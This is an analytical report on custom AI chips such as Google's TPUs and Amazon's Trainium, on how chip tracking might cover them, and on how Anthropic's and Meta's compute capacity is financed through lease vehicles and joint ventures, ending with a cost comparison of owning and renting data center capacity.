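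By August 2024 Google had also ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so Google was paying about $14,800 per H100-equivalent, more than twice what its own chips cost.

That comparison understates the TPU's cost because it leaves out Google's engineers and the rest of the server. Epoch AI thinks Google's total spending on TPU data centers was probably several times what it spent on the chips. Anthropic's purchases give a better idea of the price of a working system. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of the seventh-generation TPU, called Ironwood or TPUv7. If those orders cover the roughly 600,000 chips in the gigawatt that Broadcom planned to deliver in 2026, they come to about $35,000 per chip. Epoch AI counts each chip as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

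| Purchase | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs for Google, 2025, chips only | $6,000–6,500 | About 1 | $6,000–6,500 |
| GB200 chips ordered by Google | $37,500 | 2.53 | $14,800 |
| TPUv7 ordered by Anthropic, probably as complete racks | About $35,000 | 2.3 | About $15,200 |
| GB200 in a complete rack with networking | Under $50,000 | 2.53 | Under $19,800 |

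On these figures, Anthropic saves at most 23% by buying TPU systems instead of Nvidia's. It would save more if the $21 billion covers additional chips, and less if it would pay much less than $50,000 for a GB200. An outside customer probably gets much less of the benefit than Google does, because Google and Broadcom can both add a profit.

TPUs may also save electricity, which is often harder to get than chips. A gigawatt of IT power can run TPUv7s with the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, or GB200s with that of about 1.2 million. Both comparisons use peak speeds, and how close a developer gets to the peak depends on its software.

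### What it costs in software and flexibility

Most AI programmers have learned to write for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA software, which Digital Applied's *Amazon May Sell Its AI Chips* (2026) treats as the main barrier to selling other chips. For TPUs, the problem was having to use JAX, Google's own programming framework. Much of the industry writes in PyTorch, which Meta created, but until recently SGLang and vLLM, two of the most widely used programs for serving models, needed JAX to run on TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that versions of both programs announced in October 2026 work with PyTorch directly, mostly without rewriting.

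Frontier developers still need specialists who can get the most out of each type of chip. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead its work on optimizing models for TPUs, according to Parekh. Anthropic uses its own software to divide work among TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's chips. For a smaller developer, this engineering might cost more than the cheaper chips save.

Companies that design their own chips also have to guess what models will need. Vahdat writes that Google decided several years in advance that inference would need its own chip. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes how models have since changed from dense networks to "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each word. A chip fitted closely to one kind of model could lose much of its advantage after such a change. Google limits this risk by making both new TPUs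 able to train and serve models, though each does one job more efficiently.

Google and Amazon both still buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, and Google was among the first customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers. Many cloud customers still ask for Nvidia's chips, so a cloud company that offered only its own chips would lose business.

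### The five main programs

| Chip | Versions in 2026 | Volume | Main users | Trains frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Ironwood; four eighth-generation systems | About 2 million in 2025; forecasts above 4 million for 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta and other customers | Yes, including Gemini and Claude |
| Amazon Trainium | Trainium2 and Trainium3 | About 1.4 million Trainium2 | Anthropic and other AWS customers | Yes, including Claude |
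| Meta MTIA | MTIA | Hundreds of thousands | Meta | Not known to |
| Microsoft Maia | Maia 200 | No public estimate | Microsoft | Not known to |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | First generation | Test samples in June; first deployments due by the end of 2026 | OpenAI | No, built for inference |

Google's Ironwood TPU became generally available to cloud customers in April 2026, when Google also introduced its successors, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Google said then that both would be available later that year. The Next Web gives late 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Oracle's plan to start renting out both chips in 2027. In November 2026, Google added the 8i Max for very long inputs and the 8tx for confidential inference.

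The forecasts of more than 4 million TPUs in 2026 may be too high. About 800,000 shipped in the third quarter, so the other three quarters would have to average almost 1.1 million each. That is possible if the earlier shipments included many older, less powerful chips, because the TPUs shipped in the third quarter had twice the computing capacity of those shipped in the second.

**Trainium.** Amazon's chips train some of the world's best models, though Amazon's own lab is not among the leaders. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training partner, and trains and runs Claude on Trainium. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic has roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips, about half of all those Epoch AI counts. According to Digital Applied, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has estimated that the chip business would have annual revenue of about $50 billion as a separate company.

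Outsiders have little information about chip volumes, even for Trainium2, one of the largest chip programs in the world. Epoch AI first estimated about 2.5 million units, based on the size of Amazon's data centers for Anthropic. In March 2026, it cut the estimate to about 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed some volumes. The first estimate was almost 80% higher than the revised one.

**MTIA and Maia.** Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia are smaller programs, and both companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Introl groups the two chips with others aimed at inference. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but in 2024 alone it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's much more powerful Hopper chips. Microsoft is also due to be one of the first companies to use OpenAI's chip commercially, so its data centers could soon hold custom chips from both Microsoft and OpenAI, its largest AI customer.

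In June, test samples of OpenAI's **Jalapeño** chip were running the company's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark model in the lab at the intended speed and power. In August, OpenAI said the chip ran some open models 1.5 times faster than competing chips, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026). Axios reports that OpenAI expects significant volume in 2027. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom covers several generations of chips and runs to the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). Jalapeño is for inference, so OpenAI will keep training its models on other companies' chips for now.

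### Designers, owners and users

Until 2026, other companies normally rented TPUs through Google's cloud. In July, Google told investors it had started selling the hardware for use at customers' own sites, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026), though it still kept most of its TPUs. By the third quarter, these sales were contributing meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers, most of them presumably still renting. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) lists AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities among them.

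Several of the new customers compete with Google. Meta uses TPUs to serve AI models in production. OpenAI plans to buy TPUs too, Parekh reports, citing The Information. It couldn't install them at its Nvidia-only Ohio campus, but it might use them through Oracle. Oracle (2026) announced in October that it would offer TPUs in its cloud. Parekh reports that Oracle is buying the chips for unnamed large customers that it shares with Google. If OpenAI is one of them, it would run ChatGPT on Google-designed chips that Oracle owns and operates.

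Anthropic is the largest outside customer for TPUs. Epoch AI estimated in April that Anthropic would take 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026, some of which it leases through a special-purpose vehicle. The share could grow quickly. Anthropic's deal in April was for 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, but 22V Research (2026) reports that by September Broadcom expected Anthropic to need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. At Ironwood's power use, 5 gigawatts is enough for about 2.9 million chips, more than Google received for its entire business in 2025. The actual number will be lower if newer TPUs use more power per chip.

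Anthropic trains Claude on chips designed by two of its suppliers, Google and Amazon, so it benefits from custom hardware without running a chip program. Anthropic (2026) says that having several kinds of chip lets it give each job to the hardware that suits it best. Having a choice of suppliers also gives it some leverage, because either company would lose a huge customer if its next chip were poor. But Google decides how the next TPU is designed, and presumably puts Gemini's needs first.

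Customers that buy TPUs still depend on Google. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described a TPU system as a package that includes system software, compilers and optical networking as well as chips. A compiler translates a developer's program into instructions for the chip, so a customer that owns its TPUs will probably still need Google's updates to run new models well.

Amazon may follow Google by selling its Trainium chips to outside data centers. It was in early talks to do so in June, according to Digital Applied's summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip, but Microsoft and Oracle plan to deploy it in their data centers, and OpenAI has not said who will own the chips.

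### What this does to chip tracking

Some proposed AI rules would track chips through sales records or require safeguards in the chips themselves, such as location verification. Both are easiest to apply to Nvidia, which sells to many customers. When Google gets TPUs from Broadcom and installs them in its own buildings, there is only one sale to record. A safeguard that only Nvidia adopted would have missed TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a fifth of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold, as well as every Trainium chip.

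Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the same duties to any company that designs a powerful AI chip, even for its own use. Engineering shouldn't be an obstacle, because custom chips can include protective features when their designers have a reason to add them. Google already markets the 8tx for secure inference, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

Google's outside sales make TPUs easier to track in one respect, because each sale involves a named buyer and a delivery address, but they also make TPUs easier to smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. TPUs sold to many customers could take the same route, which is difficult for chips that never leave Google's own data centers.

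TSMC and the memory makers have a more complete view of production. An AI chip almost always needs TSMC's wafers and packaging and memory from one of the three suppliers, whether it is for Nvidia, Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI uses this dependence to estimate how much of the world's supply goes into AI chips. It estimates the total output of wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM from company disclosures and industry figures, then compares it with what known AI chips would need. TSMC wouldn't have to estimate, since its order books show how many wafers each designer bought. A regulator with access to those records could have caught the error in the first Trainium2 estimate.

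Factory records can't show where a chip goes after it leaves the factory. TSMC would have counted the smuggled Nvidia chips correctly but known nothing about their route to China. A regulator would still need the designer's delivery records or data center inspections to find out who was using them.

China's own chips are the main ones TSMC can't track, because Huawei now relies largely on Chinese factories. Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from outside analysts and estimates the volumes of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, mainly from Cambricon's annual report. To count these chips reliably, a regulator would need Chinese manufacturers' records, which would require China's cooperation.

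## How developer-controlled capacity is financed

Anthropic and Meta both use AI capacity that outside investors paid for and legally own. The contracts differ, but most of the deals follow the same steps. The developer signs a long lease for chips or a building that may not exist yet. A special-purpose vehicle then borrows from banks, insurers and private credit funds against the expected rent, and uses the money to buy the chips or put up the building. The rent repays the debt, and the assets serve as collateral, so the lenders can recover some of their money if the developer stops paying.

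A special-purpose vehicle usually holds one set of assets, leases and debts, which lets lenders judge the deal without studying everything else its sponsors own or owe. They still have to judge whether the tenant will pay rent for the whole lease. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, and its short history gave lenders little evidence of how it would cope with a downturn.

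A supplier with better credit than the tenant can reduce that risk with a backstop, as Nvidia did for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The supplier lends no money upfront but promises to cover part of the losses if the tenant defaults. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing.

### The vehicle that owns Anthropic's TPUs

In June 2026, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone launched the AI XPV Platform, a financing program. Apollo (2026) announced that the first deal would pay for more than 1 gigawatt of computing equipment for Anthropic, to go into Fluidstack-based sites from mid-2026. The three companies want the program to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

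The SPV in this first deal buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Its debt came to $34.5 billion, slightly less than the $36 billion in some early accounts. Apollo's structured finance unit, Atlas SP Partners, set up the SPV and put in $800 million of equity, which in effect makes Atlas its owner, according to a Chinese-language report by 董, *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. Atlas therefore controls the SPV with about 2% of its funding.

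The debt has three tranches, or layers, with different claims on the SPV's money.

| Layer | Amount | Return | Broadcom's support | Reported buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Banks |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Insurers and other institutions, including Apollo's insurer, Athene |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Not reported |
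| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | No | Atlas SP Partners |

The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that backs it. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

The gap between the A2 and B rates puts an upper limit on how much Broadcom's support saves. Once the SPV has drawn the full $24 billion, the A2 notes cost $1.38 billion a year in interest at 5.75%. At 8.5% they would cost $2.04 billion, or $0.66 billion more. The actual saving is smaller because the B rate also compensates investors for being repaid last, and the saving will shrink as Anthropic's rent pays down the debt.

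Even $0.66 billion is less than 4% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the first half of 2026. The backstop may have affected the loan's size more than its price. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but that doesn't show they would have lent another $30 billion on the same terms.

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic misses its lease payments for a set period, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom pays them whatever they are still owed. The B investors are paid only after that, followed by Atlas.

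If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for half their $35.3 billion cost, the sale would raise about $17.7 billion, all of which would go to the A1 and A2 investors. Broadcom would owe them the other $12.3 billion or so, and the B investors and Atlas would lose their entire investment. Broadcom would owe nothing if the racks sold for at least $30 billion, or 85% of their cost. The real amounts would probably be lower, because Anthropic will have started repaying the debt on the first racks before the last ones arrive.

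Quartz (2026) reports that Broadcom must cover the full balance owed to the A1 and A2 investors, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* points out that Broadcom's quarterly report caps the amount at $29 billion. The cap makes little practical difference, because it would leave the investors short only if the racks were nearly worthless. The $29 billion is a gross figure, before anything Broadcom could recover by selling the racks or using the lease.

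The largest unknown is how much selling the racks would recover. Cape Fear Advisors found no estimate of their secondhand value in any of the companies' filings. Google began selling TPUs for customers' own sites only this year, so there can't be much of a used market yet. A buyer would also need Google's software and a building with the right power and cooling.

The risks are also connected, because Anthropic would be most likely to default during a slump in AI demand, when used chips would be cheap and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. Broadcom acknowledged part of this in an April filing, which describes Anthropic's use of the capacity as "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Campbell and Pau, writing in The Information, consider the backstop riskier for Broadcom than similar deals are for Nvidia, which has more money to absorb a loss.

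### A second vehicle, and Broadcom as lender

The second deal, announced on October 26, provides $63 billion for the chips due from 2027, nearly twice as much as the first. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the collateral. Blackstone alone is providing the committed second-lien debt, which ranks behind the first-lien debt. Broadcom is providing support equal to the first-lien portion.

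杨 notes in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that the companies didn't disclose the size of that portion. Earlier in October, the same Chinese news site reported a plan for $42 billion of senior debt, backed by Broadcom's credit, and $18 billion of junior debt. If the final deal kept those proportions, Broadcom would be supporting 70% of the debt, compared with 87% in the first deal, and lenders would rely more on Anthropic.

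Investors also seem to be charging more for this financing. Anthropic offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10% to help finance a $60 billion package for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs, according to Chang (2026), in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*. The B investors in the first deal got 8.5%. A total return can include fees and other gains besides interest, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Chang also reports that financing costs for AI infrastructure have generally risen.

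Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic through the notes that can replace cash rent on Anthropic's equipment leases. The agreement took effect on March 31 and covers up to $42 billion. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.09 billion in a year. The rate is 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

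Broadcom could lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that could convert into Anthropic shares. The notes could finance about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year TPU lease, according to Reuters reporting in KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due at once while also restricting its use of the notes.

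Broadcom can become Anthropic's chip supplier, lessor, lender and shareholder, as well as the guarantor of its lenders. Anthropic told investors that this creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect its access to compute. Holding all these roles would give Broadcom a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business, but also a great deal of leverage if Anthropic needed to renegotiate.

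### The Fluidstack buildings

Other companies separately finance the data centers that will house the TPUs. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity for Anthropic's use. In each project, a project company borrows the money, owns the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, which leases the capacity to Anthropic.

| Project | Developer | IT capacity | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
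|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |
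| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 billion |

The average is a little below Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $12 billion per gigawatt. The developers of the first three projects borrowed much less than that, so they probably put in more of their own money or had already paid for some of the site. The loans for the last two projects may also cover interest and other costs that the rule of thumb doesn't include.

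Lake Mariner shows how the parties divide the risks. TeraWulf has promised to fund completion of the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it is ready. The lease runs for ten years, and Fluidstack can extend it twice, by five years each time. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for deployment and operating services. Google's support begins when the lease does, and in exchange Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

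If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or it can fund a termination payment that goes toward the debt. The lenders still charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 investors charge on the TPUs, which arrive as finished racks. Epoch AI thinks the higher rate reflects the limits on Google's support and the risk of construction delays, which TeraWulf's promise only partly covers.

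Google now guarantees $44 billion of rent on data centers it doesn't own, according to Dina. Broadcom's quarterly report lists Broadcom as the guarantor of the roughly $35 billion chip loan for Anthropic's expansion. Dina also cites a Bloomberg report that Google backs this loan, but that seems to confuse the chip debt with the rent on the buildings.

Anthropic could face problems at these sites even if it paid every bill on time, because Google's rights depend on whether Fluidstack pays. If Google took over a lease, a rival developer would be leasing the building that holds Anthropic's chips. Google would have good reasons to let Anthropic stay, since it has invested in Anthropic and would need someone to cover the rent. But Anthropic's legal position would depend on whether Google also had to honor Anthropic's contract with Fluidstack.

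### Leasing without Fluidstack in between

A direct lease avoids that problem. TeraWulf has signed a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion with Anthropic itself for a site in Hawesville, Kentucky. Cape Fear Advisors quotes TeraWulf's filing, which describes the payments as "expected to be supported by an investment-grade credit" without naming the company that would provide it. Even with Anthropic as the tenant, TeraWulf's lenders apparently still want a financially stronger company to back the rent.

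Theseus Infrastructure, the venture with Macquarie and GIC, may show whether investors will accept Anthropic's credit without a guarantor. Macquarie's announcement did not mention a guarantor, though one could still join when individual projects seek loans. It also gave no figures for capacity, cost or debt, and described the leases only as "long-term".

Anthropic will be the main tenant of Theseus rather than a joint-venture partner, although the three companies call it a "strategic partnership". The platform's owners will supply "the majority of the equity for each project", so someone else could hold a minority share in a particular site, but they haven't said who. Anthropic will help choose and develop the sites, but nothing announced so far gives it a vote in the company that will own its buildings.

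As at OpenAI's Ohio campus, it isn't clear whether the landlord will run only the buildings or the computers as well.

### Meta's Hyperion joint venture

Meta owns 20% of the joint venture that will hold its largest planned campus, Hyperion in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the other 80%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network connections will cost about $27 billion. The partners agreed to fund this in proportion to their shares, so Blue Owl's part is about $21.6 billion and Meta's is about $5.4 billion.

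At the outset, Meta contributed land and unfinished construction to the joint venture, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion, according to Meta (2025). Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds to the investment firm PIMCO and others. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds.

Bisnow reports that the campus will start with 2 gigawatts of AI computing. At that size, the joint venture's $27 billion budget comes to $13.5 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb for buildings alone. The budget does not include servers and networking, which would cost about another $52 billion for 2 gigawatts, so Meta will probably have to buy or lease the chips separately.

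Meta's leases run for four years, with options to extend, while leases for large data centers usually run for at least ten. On the investment blog *Study*, findvalue23 describes five four-year periods starting in June 2029, or 20 years in all, and treats them all as commitments. Meta's announcement shows that the later periods are options.

Lenders would normally worry that a tenant with a four-year lease might leave an empty building behind. Meta addressed this with a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and certain conditions apply, it must pay the joint venture an amount that depends on the campus's value at the time. The guarantee should cover all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew, at the end of years 4, 8, 12 and 16. Meta capped the payment but did not disclose the cap in its announcement.

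This guarantee works much like Broadcom's support for the TPUs, except that the tenant, Meta, provides it. Meta's credit is strong enough that it needs no outside backstop, and 董 reports that the Hyperion bonds traded in line with Meta's corporate debt. Meta also took on construction risk. According to findvalue23, it must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, in exchange for later credits, and must cover costs above 105% of the budget, which would be about $28.4 billion on a $27 billion project.

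Meta gave up legal control of the campus but kept most practical control. It manages construction and the property, and will be the only tenant of a campus designed for its needs. It can also leave after four years, an option it would not have if it owned the site. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* reports that the joint venture keeps the project largely off Meta's balance sheet.

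SpaceX has kept similar control at Colossus 2, where it still chooses who uses the chips even though outside investors hold a stake.

### Who is in control

| Deal | Equity | Debt | Lease | Who covers losses | Who runs the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU vehicle | Atlas, $0.8 billion | $34.5 billion | 5 years | Broadcom, up to $29 billion | Chips only; housed at Fluidstack-based sites |
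| Second TPU vehicle | Not disclosed | Up to $63 billion | Not disclosed | Broadcom, for the first-lien portion | Chips only |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf's project companies | $3.2 billion | 10 years, plus two 5-year options | Google, within limits | Fluidstack provides operating services |
| Theseus | Mostly Macquarie's funds and GIC | Not disclosed | "Long-term" | No guarantor announced | Theseus |
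| Hyperion | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | Part of the $27 billion cost | 4 years, with options to extend | Meta, up to an undisclosed cap | Meta |

No deal in the table is a joint venture that the developer controls through its shares. Meta has a minority stake in Hyperion, and Anthropic has no reported stake in the companies that own its TPUs or its buildings. Two of the Fluidstack sites are joint ventures, but Fluidstack, not the developer, is the partner. OpenAI's shares in SB Energy don't give it control because SB Energy is a SoftBank company.

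The developers' control comes from their leases. As long as Anthropic pays, it can decide what runs on the TPUs, and neither Atlas nor the lenders appear to have a say. Legal control of an SPV mostly covers decisions about its debts and assets, such as whether to sell the racks or whom to lease them to next.

Accounting rules add a third meaning of control. Under US rules, a company must put an SPV on its own books if it directs the activities that most affect the SPV's finances and is also exposed to its significant losses or gains. A developer may not meet both conditions and still choose every job the chips run. A balance sheet is therefore not a reliable way to tell who operates a data center, especially now that Meta has moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet, as Dina reports.

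Investors and guarantors gain power over the assets mainly when someone stops paying. Broadcom can take over the chip lease or sell the racks if Anthropic defaults, and Google has an equivalent right at Lake Mariner if Fluidstack defaults. The Hyperion joint venture can look for another tenant once Meta leaves, and can claim Meta's payment if the conditions for it are met. None of these events depends on how the developer uses its compute, so a lender could not end a lease because it disliked a training run unless the contract made that a breach.

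Selling the racks could also be harder than the contracts suggest. At the Fluidstack-based sites, the SPV owns the racks, but Fluidstack leases the building from the project company that owns it. A buyer would have to either reach an agreement with Fluidstack to keep the chips running there or find space for them elsewhere. Broadcom could avoid this by taking over the lease and finding another user, but it would still need somewhere to run the chips.

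The published accounts don't mention any right for lenders, landlords or guarantors to inspect the chips or see what runs on them, though Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it filed with its prospectus, including the chip prices. Loan contracts often let lenders check that their collateral exists and is in good condition, and these may too. But counting the racks and testing the cooling would reveal very little about which models Anthropic was training on the chips.

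## Whether developers will own more: costs and forecasts

Anthropic and Meta found investors to pay for chips and buildings, but the rent has to cover those investors' return. A developer that bought the same equipment would keep that return. Its savings would depend on the difference between the annual costs of owning and renting a megawatt of compute.

### The yearly cost of owning a megawatt

An owner pays most of the cost at the start. To compare that with rent, economists convert the purchase price into equal yearly payments. If an asset lasts *n* years and the cost of capital is *r*, each dollar spent at the start costs *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) dollars a year, which is called the capital recovery factor. They then add electricity, staff and other running costs, and divide the total by utilization, the share of time the chips are doing useful work, to get the cost of a megawatt in use.

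Epoch AI modeled the annual cost of a typical one-gigawatt American data center that a hyperscaler owns and fills with GB200s. Its capital recovery factors, which convert upfront costs into annual ones, are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building. As a rule of thumb, servers and networking cost $26 million upfront per megawatt of IT power and the building costs $12 million, which come to about $6.2 million and $1.6 million a year. Electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $0.6 million. Staff, maintenance, water and taxes bring the annual total to $8.5 million per megawatt, or about $2 per chip per hour.

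Epoch AI also gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Other IT equipment adds about 14% to the power, so dividing by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of total IT power, close to the $38 billion used here.

A cost of capital of about 9%, a chip life of five and a half years and a building life of 14 years would reproduce both of the model's factors. The interest-rate rows below use those lifetimes.

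| Assumption changed | Owner's cost per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| None | $8.5 million |
| IT equipment lasts 3 years | About $13 million |
| IT equipment lasts 7 years | About $7 million |
| Cost of capital is 6% | $7.7 million |
| Cost of capital is 12% | $9.2 million |
| Chips are busy 71% of the time | $12.0 million per megawatt in use |
| Chips are busy half the time | $17 million per megawatt in use |

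Chip life affects the yearly cost much more than the interest rate does. Doubling the cost of capital from 6% to 12% raises the yearly cost by only 20%, while shortening the equipment's life from seven years to three nearly doubles it. Each extra percentage point of interest still costs about $260 million a year on a one-gigawatt site, so OpenAI had good reason to prefer Oracle's borrowing terms to its own.

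Epoch AI uses 71% utilization only to calculate electricity costs, so its $8.5 million figure doesn't include the cost of idle chips. Owners pay for idle time, but so do developers renting under take-or-pay contracts. Low utilization favors renting only if the developer can rent by the hour or return the machines early.

### What renting costs

Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, puts recent rental deals with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt per year. That is nearly twice the owner's cost, but the deals are for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which may cost more to buy. Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, owning would cost as much as renting only if Vera Rubin equipment cost about $57 billion per gigawatt, 2.2 times as much as GB200 equipment. If the chips lasted only three years, the break-even equipment cost would fall to about $35 billion per gigawatt.

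Short-term rental costs far more. Parekh reports that in November 2026 SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google already pay. A megawatt supports about 480 GB200s, so the new price is about $42 million to $50 million per megawatt per year, about three times Peterson's figure. Renters are paying for capacity that is available now and can be given up on 90 days' notice.

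A developer can also lease the building and either buy or lease the chips. Peterson puts the price of a powered shell at $2 million per megawatt per year. The table adds that to Epoch AI's GB200 costs. The third row assumes a five-year chip lease at 10% interest, after which the chips are worth nothing. The 10% rate is probably too high, since Blackstone's reported return of more than 10% would apply to only part of a financing package.

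| Arrangement | Chips and network | Building | Running costs | Total per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own everything | $6.2 million | $1.6 million | $0.7 million | $8.5 million |
| Own the chips, lease the shell | $6.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.7 million | $8.9 million |
| Lease the chips and the shell | $6.9 million | $2.0 million | $0.7 million | $9.6 million |
| Rent from a neocloud (Vera Rubin) | Included | Included | Included | About $16 million |

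On these figures, a developer can get about 85% of the saving by leasing directly, without owning anything. Most of the saving comes from avoiding the neocloud's margin, which covers its staff, its software and the risk that it can't rent the chips out again. A developer that leases directly takes on that work and risk itself.

### What the calculation leaves out

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies do some things themselves when they could buy everything from others. He answered that using a market has its own costs, including finding suppliers and negotiating and enforcing contracts. A company brings an activity in-house when that costs less than using the market.

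Oliver Williamson later studied which transactions are most costly. Some assets are worth much more to one trading partner than to anyone else. After one side has paid for such an asset, the other can demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up. Williamson expected companies to deal with it by owning the asset or signing long contracts with strong safeguards.

**Dependence on a rival.** Nvidia's chips don't fit the hold-up problem well, because almost any AI company can use them. Capacity on a particular date is harder to replace. *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for small clusters of H100s and H200s had sold out completely. Customers had already booked all the capacity due online before August or September 2026. A developer that lost a large cluster then might have had to wait months for another, which would have given its supplier a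 great deal of leverage. A supplier with its own AI models would also gain from a competitor's delay.

Custom chips make developers more dependent on their suppliers. In 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that Anthropic's denser models suit TPUs and OpenAI's sparser ones suit Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's models, which were designed around Nvidia's Hopper chips, run poorly on TPUs. Anthropic would therefore still depend on Google even if it owned its TPUs, and being able to run Claude on other chips probably protects it better than ownership would.

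Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) defined ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. By that definition, ownership matters less for chips than for buildings. A five-year lease covers most of a chip's useful life, so the chip's owner has few decisions left to make. Over a 20-year building lease, the landlord and tenant will probably disagree about things they didn't think to include, such as who gets any spare power.

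**Powered sites.** A developer can't always buy what it needs at the cost in Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI points out that a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment on order is very different from empty land. Different companies hold the good sites, so a developer that leases from several companies can build on several sites at once.

The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that Anthropic is pressing its partners to deliver sooner because every server it switches on early could be very profitable. Peterson estimates that 2 gigawatts would bring Anthropic $45 billion a year, or $22.5 million per megawatt, if its chips were busy 60% of the time and it sold half of that output at $1.75 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). This estimate is consistent with the $11.6 billion of second-quarter revenue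 that Forlini reports.

After paying $16 million in rent per megawatt, Anthropic would have $6.5 million left. If it instead owned capacity that opened a year later, it would lose that $6.5 million but then save $7.5 million a year, making up the loss within a year of opening. This assumes that its revenue per megawatt stays the same, but Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell by almost half between late August and November. Speed is therefore a good reason to rent during construction but a weaker reason to rent permanently. Owners can also build quickly. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI's Colossus 2 was on course to reach gigawatt scale in 12 months.

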